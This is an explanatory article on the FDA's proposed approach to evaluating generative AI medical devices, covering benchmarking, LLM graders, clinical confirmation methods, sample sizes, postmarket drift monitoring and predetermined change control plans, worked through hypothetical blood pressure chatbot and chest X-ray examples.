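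CDRH wants graders to be independent of both the company and the developer of the foundation model. It also asks whether qualified third parties could keep test sets secret, run parts of the assessment or provide expert graders. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the open questions. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across submissions. That would improve on the current practice of each company writing its own test, although companies would also start building products to suit the exam.

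### When a language model does the grading

Expert graders are expensive. If two doctors both grade 10,000 answers at three minutes per answer, they need 1,000 hours in total. A language model could grade the same answers overnight. CDRH seems open to this, writing that its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM."

Innolitics takes this to mean that a language model may serve as a grader if it is independent, qualified for the clinical field and validated against human grades. That goes a little further than CDRH does, and Innolitics sells such testing systems. Still, the agency probably would not discuss a grader's independence if it meant to reject language models as graders.

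A grader built on the same model as the chatbot may not be independent, because it could share the chatbot's mistakes and mark them correct. A grader built on another supplier's model is better, but the two models may have learned the same outdated advice from the same websites.

Innolitics suggests that experts grade perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 answers and that the company use those grades to set up a model to grade the rest. Under its October 2024 pre-submission, engineers and radiologists would audit the grading model against acceptance rates above 95 percent. High agreement alone is not enough. If 1 percent of the chatbot's 10,000 answers were dangerous, a model that approved everything would agree with the experts 99 percent of the time but miss all 100 dangerous answers.

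The company needs to know what share of dangerous answers the grader catches. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about ten dangerous ones. Even if the grader caught all ten, it might still miss about a quarter of dangerous answers overall. The company could get a better estimate by having experts write dangerous answers or by collecting them from a deliberately weakened version of the chatbot. Experts should also read every answer the grader flags and a sample of those it approves.

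### Five forms of clinical confirmation

CDRH describes five ways to confirm a device's performance in clinical conditions. Innolitics presents them in increasing order of rigor and patient exposure. CDRH says a prospective study might not always be necessary and asks how companies should choose among the five.

The simplest method is retrospective evaluation, in which the company runs the device on inputs from real patients whose care is already over. The company may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study of this general type, in which researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model in several experiments, including one on 76 real emergency department cases. The model matched and often outperformed the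 doctors.

Old records include the gaps, contradictions and typing errors that test writers tend to leave out. But they lack answers to questions nobody asked at the time, so the tester may be unable to reply if the blood pressure chatbot asks whether a patient from last March had blurred vision. The records also can't show what the patient would have done with the chatbot's advice.

In shadow deployment, the device runs in a live clinical workflow while its outputs stay hidden from the clinicians giving care. This shows whether the device works with current patients and the hospital's actual data feeds, and how often it would have raised an alarm. Because the clinicians don't see the outputs, this method can't show whether they would have understood, ignored or over-trusted them.

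A chatbot is awkward to test this way because patients can't converse with it while it's hidden. The company could feed it the messages that patients send to a nurse, but their replies would answer the nurse's questions rather than the chatbot's. The company also needs to decide beforehand what happens if the chatbot detects an emergency that the nurse has missed. Ignoring the emergency to protect the experiment would be hard to defend, so someone independent has to watch the outputs and have the authority to step in.

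Standardized patients are actors whom medical schools train to play the same case consistently. They can hold a full conversation with the chatbot and act out a stroke without endangering anyone. They are particularly useful for testing follow-up questions and drift. Their weakness is that they know their script, while a real patient may be frightened, not realize that the numbness in her hand matters, or stop typing halfway through.

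In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge how the device handled real cases. They may or may not know which answers came from the device, but blinding them is better where possible because some doctors will be harsher on a machine and others too trusting. Adjudication suits open-ended answers, where several responses may be acceptable. It measures whether doctors approve of the advice, which can differ from whether the advice helped the patient, especially if the usual practice is wrong.

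The last form is a prospective study, in which patients or their clinicians use the device. The strongest version is a randomized trial, which assigns the device by chance. Only this kind of study can show directly that patients do better with the chatbot than without it. It can also reveal effects that nobody thought to test, such as patients measuring their blood pressure twenty times a day out of worry. But it is slow and expensive, is usually too small to find rare harms, and examines one version of a product that may have changed by the time the results arrive.

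The ladder's order is imperfect, since tests with actors come after shadow deployment but expose no real patients. A company would do better to choose the method that addresses what its benchmarks left uncertain. For the chatbot's emergency advice, the main uncertainty is how real patients describe symptoms and respond to warnings, so shadow deployment alone would be a poor choice. It could be a very good choice for a tool that drafts dose changes for clinicians.

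### How many cases are enough

The blood pressure company tests its chatbot on 300 independent emergencies, and the chatbot recognizes all of them. The company can then say with 95 percent confidence only that the chatbot misses no more than about 1 percent of emergencies, because a chatbot that missed 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of recognizing all 300.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under 0.1 percent, the company needs about 3,000 cases with no misses, or about 4,750 if it allows for one.

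A product that meets the goal can easily fail this test. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 2,000 has half the miss rate of the one-in-1,000 goal, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. The company has to either build a much safer product than the goal requires or pay for a much larger test.

Those 3,000 cases also have to be emergencies. If 20 in every 1,000 users with a reading above 180/120 need emergency care, the company would have to follow 150,000 such readings to observe 3,000 emergencies. No start-up would do that before sale. It could instead write 3,000 emergencies for a benchmark, but they have to differ from each other. If it writes 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, and the chatbot tends to handle all the wordings of a scenario the same way, the 3,000 test runs provide evidence closer to that from 100 cases, and the miss rate could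 be as high as about 3 percent.

The 0.1 percent limit applies only to emergencies like the ones in the test, so testing needs both benchmarking and clinical confirmation. A benchmark can include enough rare emergencies to put a limit on the miss rate, and a smaller clinical study can check whether real patients describe emergencies the way the benchmark does. If they don't, the limit doesn't apply to those patients, however many cases the benchmark includes.

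Lenz considers the forms of clinical confirmation reasonable and expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part. CDRH concedes that such studies may not be large enough to measure traditional effectiveness, and asks how companies should set sample sizes and endpoints. Innolitics recommends measuring an error rate, with a language model grading all the answers and humans grading some of them. This makes large samples practical, but any errors the model misses raise the upper bound that the test can place on the error rate. If the model catches only 90 percent of dangerous answers, finding none in 3,000 cases shows that the true rate is below about 0.11 percent.

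### Choosing a comparator

The FDA cannot judge whether a device is good enough from its error rate alone, even if the estimate is perfect. For open-ended outputs, CDRH suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes CDRH as saying the relevant question might be whether the device does at least as well as "a reference clinician on the same task".

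A panel determines the correct answers, while the median clinician's score sets the minimum the device must reach. A company that uses the median clinician still needs a set of correct answers to calculate that score. The blood pressure company, for example, might have five specialists agree on the right response to 200 patient messages, then give the same messages to 50 family doctors. If the median family doctor gets 170 right, the chatbot has to get at least 170 right.

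A chatbot could meet that pass mark and still make more dangerous mistakes than the doctor. The doctor's 30 mistakes may consist mostly of sending healthy people to hospital, while the chatbot's 30 include several missed strokes. The company should therefore compare serious errors separately. Also, about half of doctors do better than the median, so a chatbot that only matches it may be a step down for a patient who already has a good doctor.

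A Microsoft study in Science shows how much an AI's measured advantage depends on the doctors it is compared with. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests while several AI "doctors" debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians were right in 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. Letting the doctors look things up cut the AI's advantage from nearly four times as accurate to a little over twice.

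An earlier version of the research reported scores of 85.5 percent for the AI and 20 percent for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The 36 percent figure addresses the objection about textbooks, but not TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle cases this difficult. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent, so its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still very large.

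CDRH also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This is the fairest test of whether a rural patient benefits. But if the FDA used only this comparison, a company could sell a weaker product to people with poor access to doctors, so the FDA would also need a minimum standard. If a clinician will approve the chatbot's dose changes, the company should test the clinician and chatbot together, because even a good chatbot can make the pair perform worse if the clinician stops checking.

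### Do benchmark scores predict performance with patients?

MAI-DxO's score shows that AI can solve hard diagnostic puzzles when a simulation answers its questions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study in the hospital's emergency department and wards, which should be much more informative.

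The best evidence of a gap comes from a study of members of the public using chatbots. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three language models or whatever source they normally would. Each person read medical scenarios, then named the likely condition and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

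Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45 percent. They did no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always follow the models' correct suggestions.

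The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient hasn't mentioned. The participants were also only imagining that they were ill. But the gap between 95 and 35 percent is too large for a company to assume that its own product doesn't have the same problem. The researchers also tried replacing the people with simulated patients, but the simulations failed to predict how the real users would do, which is a warning for any company that plans to rely on virtual patients. For a chatbot that serves the public, a test with real laypeople seems essential, even if it takes place outside a clinic with made-up scenarios.

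CDRH names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks. A benchmark is contaminated when its test questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. It is saturated when the best models all score so highly that the test no longer shows which is better.

MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is an example of saturation. Google's Med-Gemini answered 91.1 percent of the questions correctly in 2024. Clinicians who checked the questions for Google judged 7.4 percent unfit for use because of missing information, wrong answers or more than one reasonable reading. A model that already scores near the maximum may gain points by reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

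*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested whether models were reasoning through such questions. It replaced the right answer in 68 of them with "None of the other answers". A model that understood the medicine should have rejected the remaining options. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and fell least for those designed for step-by-step reasoning. The drop shows that a high score on the original test depended partly on its familiar format. It doesn't prove that the models had memorized the questions, because "none of the others" is a harder kind of answer for people too.

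Because of these problems, two features of benchmarking as CDRH defines it can make a test less reliable. Wilson Sonsini summarizes the definition as well-defined, published and reusable tests. Publishing a test lets outsiders inspect it and compare devices, but the questions may then end up in the next model's training data. Reusing a test causes a similar problem even if it is unpublished, because a company that studies its failures and tries again will gradually fit its product to the test. A compromise would be to publish the method and some examples, keep the scored cases with a third party, and replace those cases regularly.

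### Objections to the competency approach

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification, which checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. She doubts that the new terms will make things clearer, especially for companies that must fit generative functions into larger products and document the tests in an existing quality system. Covington also finds that CDRH's methods match familiar concepts, and it sees no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

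She is largely right about the terms, and a company should label its tests in the older vocabulary that its quality system already uses. The list of elements is more useful than the new names. A chatbot company couldn't tell from the word "validation" that it should test for over-refusal or emotional manipulation. CDRH could keep the list and drop most of the new terminology.

Her more serious objection is that CDRH does not explain how to write design requirements for a device whose answers vary. But a company can specify how the device must behave without prescribing its words. For example, it could require that when a user reports a blood pressure reading above 180/120 and any symptom from a fixed list, the chatbot advises emergency care in its next message, with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 cases. This is much like a rubric with a permitted error rate. CDRH could answer most of the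 objection by including a few example requirements like this in its guidance.

The analogy with doctors also has a weakness. An exam of a few hundred questions is strong evidence of a medical graduate's ability partly because examiners know she has spent years with patients while teachers watched her work. If she can diagnose a rare hormonal disorder, she almost certainly knows that a crushed leg is an emergency. A language model's abilities can be much more uneven, so success on hard questions is weaker evidence that it will answer easy ones correctly. A chatbot's blind spot also affects more people than a doctor's, because the chatbot repeats its mistake with everyone who asks.

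Bergman, Patel and their coauthors would require supervised practice, which addresses part of this problem. CDRH is considering a weaker requirement, under which a company might complete clinical confirmation with old records and not use the device with any patients before sale. This is sensible for a low-risk function, but it could allow a chatbot that decides who needs an ambulance to be sold after testing without any supervised practice.

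Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that it is unrealistic to ask exhausted clinicians to supervise a device by auditing every output. Unlike a medical graduate, a device can be tested on 3,000 emergencies in an afternoon and on a new set the next day. The blood pressure company should test its chatbot extensively this way and save its clinicians' time for watching real patients use it.

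## Monitoring a device in use

A blood pressure chatbot that passes every test before sale can still get worse afterwards. Its users may be older than the company expected, doctors may adopt a new treatment guideline, or the foundation model may change. Engineers call such a change in performance "drift."

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), the agency named changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the possible causes of declining performance. All of these can happen without any change to the device's software.

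### What makers must already do after sale

A manufacturer has to tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days. Hospitals have to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

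Manufacturers must also run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing a product and correcting its faults. In comments quoted by RAPS, MDMA, a device makers' association, said this system requires companies to gather feedback after sale, handle complaints, control products that do not meet their specifications, and use what they learn to make improvements.

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may order a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already on the market (Coleman, 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*). It can do so only for certain Class II and Class III devices, such as those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

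Reports and complaints depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a gradual decline is easy to miss. Suppose the sensitivity of the chest X-ray tool falls from 92 to 87 percent. Among 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a collapsed lung, the tool now misses 26 cases instead of 16. A radiologist still reads the ten extra X-rays, but late, and may never learn that the tool failed to flag them. If one hospital does complain, the company already knows that its tool misses some cases, so another miss looks normal. Detecting the decline requires comparing the number of misses with the number of patients who had the condition, and individual event reports don't include the number of patients.

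The quality system has a similar gap. Lenz points out that a design change triggers new verification after release. If the patients change but the software doesn't, the company may have no occasion to repeat its tests.

AHA (2025), the American Hospital Association's reply to the FDA's request, criticizes the event reporting tool for having categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital serves. Those fields would make each report more informative, but errors that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

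### Repeating the benchmarks

CDRH's discussion paper describes ways to look for a decline in a device's performance without waiting for a complaint. The simplest is to rerun the benchmarks periodically and compare the results with thresholds set before sale.

The company should investigate any clear fall from the chatbot's original score, even if the chatbot stays above the pass mark. Suppose the chatbot needed 95 percent on a set of 1,000 cases and scored 98 percent. If its score later fell to 95 percent, it would still pass, but it would be making 50 errors instead of 20. Such a large rise is almost certainly not due to chance.

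Frequent testing produces false alarms. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests. If a chatbot's answers vary from run to run and the manufacturer sets the alarm so that an unchanged chatbot triggers it one night in 20, staff will investigate about 18 false alarms a year. They can reduce that number by rerunning the test before they investigate, or by requiring a larger drop in the test score to trigger the alarm.

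Repeated benchmarks are good for finding changes in the device, including a change that the foundation model's supplier didn't announce, but much worse for finding changes outside it, such as in its users or in medical practice. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA sees shifting patient populations and data environments as reasons for re-benchmarking, but an old set of cases won't reflect those shifts. If many users start sending voice messages, a benchmark of typed messages won't show how well the chatbot understands them. The answer key can also go out of date. When doctors adopt a new blood pressure target, a chatbot that still recommends the old one will keep scoring well until someone corrects the key. The company needs to add new cases and keep some old ones so that it can compare scores over time.

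### Having clinicians review real conversations

Another method is to have clinicians check a sample of what real users typed and what the device replied. In CDRH's version, these clinicians are independent, according to Innolitics. RAPS reports that members of the FDA's advisory committee suggested something similar in 2024. Makers could periodically review chat transcripts, and users could report errors to the maker and to a central database.

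Suppose the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error, such as telling someone with stroke symptoms to rest, in 0.2 percent of them, or 100. If clinicians review 500 of the month's conversations at random, they can expect to see one of these errors. The chance that they see none is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

If the error rate doubles, the chatbot makes 200 serious errors a month, and the reviewers have a 13.5 percent chance of seeing none. Finding no errors in a month is therefore only weak evidence that the rate hasn't doubled. Finding one or two is also weak evidence of a change, since those counts are common at the old rate. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find three or more, it will have about one false alarm a year and miss the doubled rate in two months out of three.

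To detect a doubling reliably, the company needs a sample of about 6,000 conversations a month. Reviewers would then expect to find 12 errors at the old rate and 24 at the new one. If the company investigated whenever they found 19 or more, it would catch the doubling in the first month about 87 percent of the time and have a false alarm roughly once every two years. But at five minutes per conversation, the reviews would take 500 hours a month instead of about 42. The company could instead combine its monthly samples of 500 over a year, which also makes 6,000. But if the rate doubled at the start of that year, the chatbot would make about 1,200 additional serious errors by the end of it.

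**Targeted sampling** finds more serious errors with the same amount of review. Suppose 2,000 of the monthly conversations mention a very high reading or a symptom such as chest pain, and 60 of the 100 serious errors occur in these. The serious error rate in this group is 3 percent, so 400 of its conversations should contain about 12 such errors, the same number expected in 6,000 conversations chosen at random. The company can review those 400 and still have time for 100 others.

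It should spend that time on conversations that the filter did not select. A filter that looks for "chest pain" or "slurred speech" will skip a patient who writes that her arm feels funny, and the chatbot may have missed the significance of that too. A sample of 100 is far too small to measure the error rate in this larger group, because even if the reviewers find nothing wrong, they can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. The random reviews are meant to find the occasional kind of mistake that nobody thought to look for. The company also has to keep the two results separate, because a 3 percent error rate in the riskiest conversations is a poor guide to the rate in average ones.

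Clinicians can judge only what is in the conversation. If a patient never mentioned his chest pain, advice to rest may look sensible. The company would learn more by asking users a few days later what happened, or by obtaining hospital records. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* notes that obtaining records raises questions of patient consent and health privacy law.

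### Tracking drift

The remaining method in the discussion paper is to monitor for signs of declining performance. A company can do much of this automatically by tracking data it can collect without knowing the right answers. For the blood pressure chatbot, this might include users' ages, the languages they write in, the average reading, and how often the chatbot recommends emergency care.

Large numbers make this method sensitive. Suppose the chatbot normally sends 2 percent of its 50,000 monthly conversations, or 1,000, to emergency care. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about 60, so a fall to 750 would be obvious.

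The company still wouldn't know what caused the fall. The chatbot might be missing emergencies, or a large employer might have signed up thousands of healthy young workers. An unchanged total can also be misleading. If the chatbot starts to miss 100 real emergencies a month and sends 100 more healthy people to hospital, the total stays the same.

People should therefore look more closely when an alert occurs. Mondaq gives the example of a company that combines automated drift alerts with periodic review by radiologists. The blood pressure company could decide in advance that if emergency referrals fall by 10 percent, clinicians will review 200 high-risk conversations within a week. It should also decide who may switch off a feature if those reviews find problems. The FDA asked about such triggers in its 2025 request, according to 24x7 Magazine.

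### Can software supervise software?

CDRH also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Such an agent could read every conversation. Suppose 100 of 50,000 conversations contain serious errors, and the agent catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 590 conversations. Clinicians would find 90 serious errors by reading them, compared with about one by reading 500 conversations at random.

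That would be a large improvement, but it depends on the 90 percent figure, which the company would struggle to check. The errors the agent missed would be scattered among the more than 49,000 conversations it passed as safe. A random sample of 500 of those conversations would probably contain no errors, whether the agent had missed 10 or 50. The company could plant known errors, as it would to check a grading model, but these will resemble the mistakes it already knows about.

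If the agent and the chatbot share a foundation model, an update could also make both worse at the same time. Innolitics has proposed an even more automated system, in which a model writes synthetic test cases suited to each site, software determines the right answers, and a nightly run compares those answers with the device's output. This could work well for a tool that drafts radiology reports. A chatbot that talks to patients would be harder to test this way, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients are a poor guide to how real ones behave.

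Agents seem well suited to the first reading, as long as clinicians judge what they flag and the company keeps testing them. An agent that blocks dangerous answers before users see them would do even more good. It would be part of the device, so the company would have to test it before sale.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

In the discussion paper, CDRH asks whether it should rely more on monitoring after sale and "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper and urges companies that answer only one of the 26 questions to answer this one.

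It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch. The company also has to pay for the study before it has any revenue, which can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product, and continues as they and the product change. The FDA similarly noted in its 2025 request that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are useful as a baseline but are not designed to predict behavior in changing, real-world conditions, Medical Device Network reported.

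Rare errors strengthen the case for monitoring after sale, because no start-up could observe enough real emergencies before then. It would need about 3,000 to show a miss rate below one in 1,000. If 1 percent of the blood pressure chatbot's 50,000 monthly conversations involve a real emergency, the company would see 3,000 within six months of reaching that size. Delaying sale can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from them.

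But if the chatbot's true miss rate is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, it will give patients the wrong advice in about 30 of those 3,000 emergencies instead of three. The company will discover the higher rate only after those patients have received the wrong advice, and only if it finds out what happened to them.

Companies may also fail to do the monitoring. A company needs evidence to get its device authorized, but once the device is on sale it has less incentive to look for errors, because a diligent search costs money and may lead to a recall. A start-up can run out of money while patients are still using its product. Kellie Owens, the New York University ethicist, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to supply products that keep working well but that, in her experience, "that's not always happening." Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies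 themselves for updates.

Innolitics replies that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway. That may be true, but it weakens the argument for a trade, because the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in return for monitoring that serious manufacturers would already do. It would get good monitoring from less serious ones only if it could enforce its demands.

CDRH's guidance on weighing benefits and risks in De Novo and premarket approval decisions already says that the center may authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if data will be collected after sale. According to Lenz, the center has been reluctant to do this in practice. She suggests that if it does so for generative AI devices, it might become more willing to do so for other kinds.

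Lenz's doubts about the FDA's powers after sale also apply to monitoring, and she adds that the quality system regulation may need updating. The agency can already order data collection under Section 522, and it can attach special controls (requirements for a particular type of device) when it grants a De Novo request. The problem is greater for 510(k) devices, which generally need no monitoring plan. The AHA says that over 96 percent of AI-enabled devices reach the market by that route.

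The AHA has instead proposed letting developers get several uses of the same technology cleared under fewer 510(k) submissions if they supply a detailed monitoring plan, with special controls. This would save companies some paperwork and fees, which the AHA says they often pass on to hospitals as higher prices. The proposal seems less risky than accepting weaker evidence, provided that the company still has to show that each use is safe.

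A limited launch would make CDRH's trade easier to accept. If the blood pressure company capped its chatbot at 6,000 conversations in the first month and had clinicians review all of them, it would learn about as much as it would from sampling 6,000 of 50,000. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, patients would experience about 12 serious errors that month instead of 100. The FDA could require the company to show that it had met a preset target before expanding. Even so, a limited launch would be a poor way to find out whether an autonomous system can safely start a clot-dissolving drug.

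### Who should do the monitoring?

CDRH asks how manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies should divide the work, according to Arnold & Porter. The FDA's advisers struggled with this question in 2024. Some thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers, and others thought it might lie with the health systems that deploy the devices, RAPS reported. One adviser, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance mattered more than national governance because values often differ from place to place.

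The FDA's 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive found that they differed largely by group. Hospitals and doctors wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American College of Surgeons said vendors should do it, not surgeons or other clinicians. Provider groups took much the same position on generative devices in October 2026.

The AHA accepts that hospitals have a role in evaluating the tools they use. But it argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, because the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes flaws hard for hospitals to find. It wants standards for what vendors measure, when a result requires further evaluation, and how vendors inform users. Depending on a device's classification, vendors might have to revalidate it periodically or monitor it continuously. The AHA would exempt administrative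 software and the decision support tools that Congress excluded from the device definition.

Device makers mostly oppose new requirements. AdvaMed argues that the quality system already provides robust mechanisms and that no single approach to monitoring suits every AI device. Olympus, which makes endoscopes and other surgical equipment, points out that manufacturers already examine device logs and complaints. These duties give the FDA a basis for asking how a company looks for drift. But they don't specify how many conversations the company should review or what fall in performance is too large, and these details separate a strong monitoring plan from a weak one.

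MDMA would reserve special monitoring for special circumstances. It says that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves after release, may carry lower risk and might not need monitoring after sale, while models that keep learning might. Locking a model removes one source of drift, but it doesn't prevent drift caused by new patients, new equipment or new medical practice, and a locked model can't adapt to any of them. The X-ray tool could be locked and still lose accuracy when a hospital buys different machines.

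Hospitals now appear to differ widely in how well they monitor AI. Owens told MedTech Dive that New York University and similar academic centers scrutinize their AI tools closely. The AHA says that some hospitals, particularly those in rural or poorer communities, may lack the staff for continuing measurement, and that many of these have not deployed AI tools at all. The AHA has an interest in sparing its members this work, but a small hospital can't do what a university hospital with its own data scientists can. A rule that relied on hospitals to detect drift would protect patients least in the places with the fewest specialists to catch a mistake.

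Manufacturers can't do all the monitoring either. The X-ray company can see what its tool flagged at every hospital, but each hospital holds the CT scans and final diagnoses that show whether the tool was right. A sensible division would have the manufacturer design the monitoring, pay for it and act on the results, while hospitals supply outcomes, report errors and remain responsible for using the tool as its labelling says. The FDA would have to check that both do their part. According to Coleman, former commissioner Robert Califf has said that the agency cannot oversee AI after sale on its own.

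Patients raised points with the FDA that neither side had emphasized. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a nonprofit for patients' rights in health technology, wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests, confusion or distress, and that little of this appears in traditional reports. Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist with a chronic condition, wanted patients to know when AI is used in their care and when a company updates the model.

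Their comments matter most for products that people use at home, like the blood pressure chatbot. There may be no hospital to notice a mistake or send back a diagnosis, so the company has to get that information from its users. It could put a button for reporting a bad answer in every conversation and contact everyone the chatbot sent to emergency care. It should also follow up with some of the people the chatbot told to stay at home, because the most dangerous errors will be in that group.

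## Managing model changes after authorization

When monitoring shows that a device is performing worse, its maker will usually want to change the software. The maker of the chest X-ray tool might find that the tool misses more collapsed lungs at hospitals with a new type of X-ray machine. Retraining the model on images from those machines could fix the problem, but the FDA would not have reviewed the retrained version.

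### When a change needs a new submission

A company with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before it makes a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The company makes the initial assessment of whether a change requires a submission. If the X-ray company corrects a spelling mistake on the settings page, it only has to record the change in its quality system. Retraining the model will often require a submission because it can change which patients the tool flags.

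New submissions are a slow way to update a product that could improve every few months. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to authorize a change control plan together with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Section 515C covers 510(k) clearance and premarket approval, and the FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests.

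A predetermined change control plan can shorten a company's wait to release a model change, but the company must still test the change. The FDA expects the company to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* concludes that a plan can still bring model improvements to market much sooner if the company follows it exactly.

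The FDA finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three-part structure.

Section 515C also covers devices without AI. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* lists a separate FDA draft, published in August 2024, on predetermined change control plans for medical devices in general. The final version may be the unnamed guidance carried over to the fiscal 2027 A-list. Makers of AI devices don't need to wait for it.

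### The three parts of a plan

In the **description of modifications**, the company lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain the model to raise sensitivity from 92 to 95 percent on the same type of X-ray" might be acceptable. The company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it suggests that companies set limits on automatic changes and discuss them with the agency beforehand.

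Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve performance and accepting the same kind of input from another manufacturer's scanner. A company might also plan to improve the device for a specific group within its existing patient population.

The **modification protocol** describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the passing criteria in advance and commits the company to record any change that fails and not release it. The company may repeat a failed test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without that restriction, it could keep testing until a version passed by chance. A version with a 20 percent chance of passing each test would have a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

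In the **impact assessment**, the company compares each changed version with the original device, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how its tests control those risks. It also has to consider the changes' combined effect. Raising the X-ray tool's sensitivity and supporting new machines, for example, may each cause a few more false alarms. Radiologists might tolerate either increase alone but start ignoring the tool if both happen.

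### What a plan cannot do

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and a device with a 510(k) must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA says changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device.

The FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan only as part of a marketing submission, though a company can ask for comments on its plan in a pre-submission. Changing an authorized plan generally requires another marketing submission.

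If a company modifies a device in a way that departs from its change plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and could seek a seizure or an injunction. A company may skip a planned change or file a new submission for it instead.

Congress also limited how competitors can use a changed device. A company that chooses the X-ray tool as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the X-ray company later improved under its plan. This keeps unreviewed versions out of the comparison, but the competitor may only have to match an older, weaker tool. An improved version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

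### Retraining the X-ray tool for new machines

In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a tool that checks feeding tube placement on chest X-rays plans to retrain the tool and support more X-ray machines. The X-ray company could write a similar plan. If its tool were cleared for machines from two manufacturers, for example, the plan could allow the company to add other machines whose images meet a stated minimum quality.

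The company needs training images of both healthy and affected patients from each type of machine. Otherwise, the model could learn to treat the look of a machine's images as a sign of disease.

The plan calls for a test set of 300 patients with a collapsed lung and 600 without, all X-rayed on the new machines at hospitals that supplied no training data. The developers never see the test images, and the company collects new ones for each later update. The FDA does not forbid reusing test images, but it asks how the company will keep developers from learning about the test set through repeated results.

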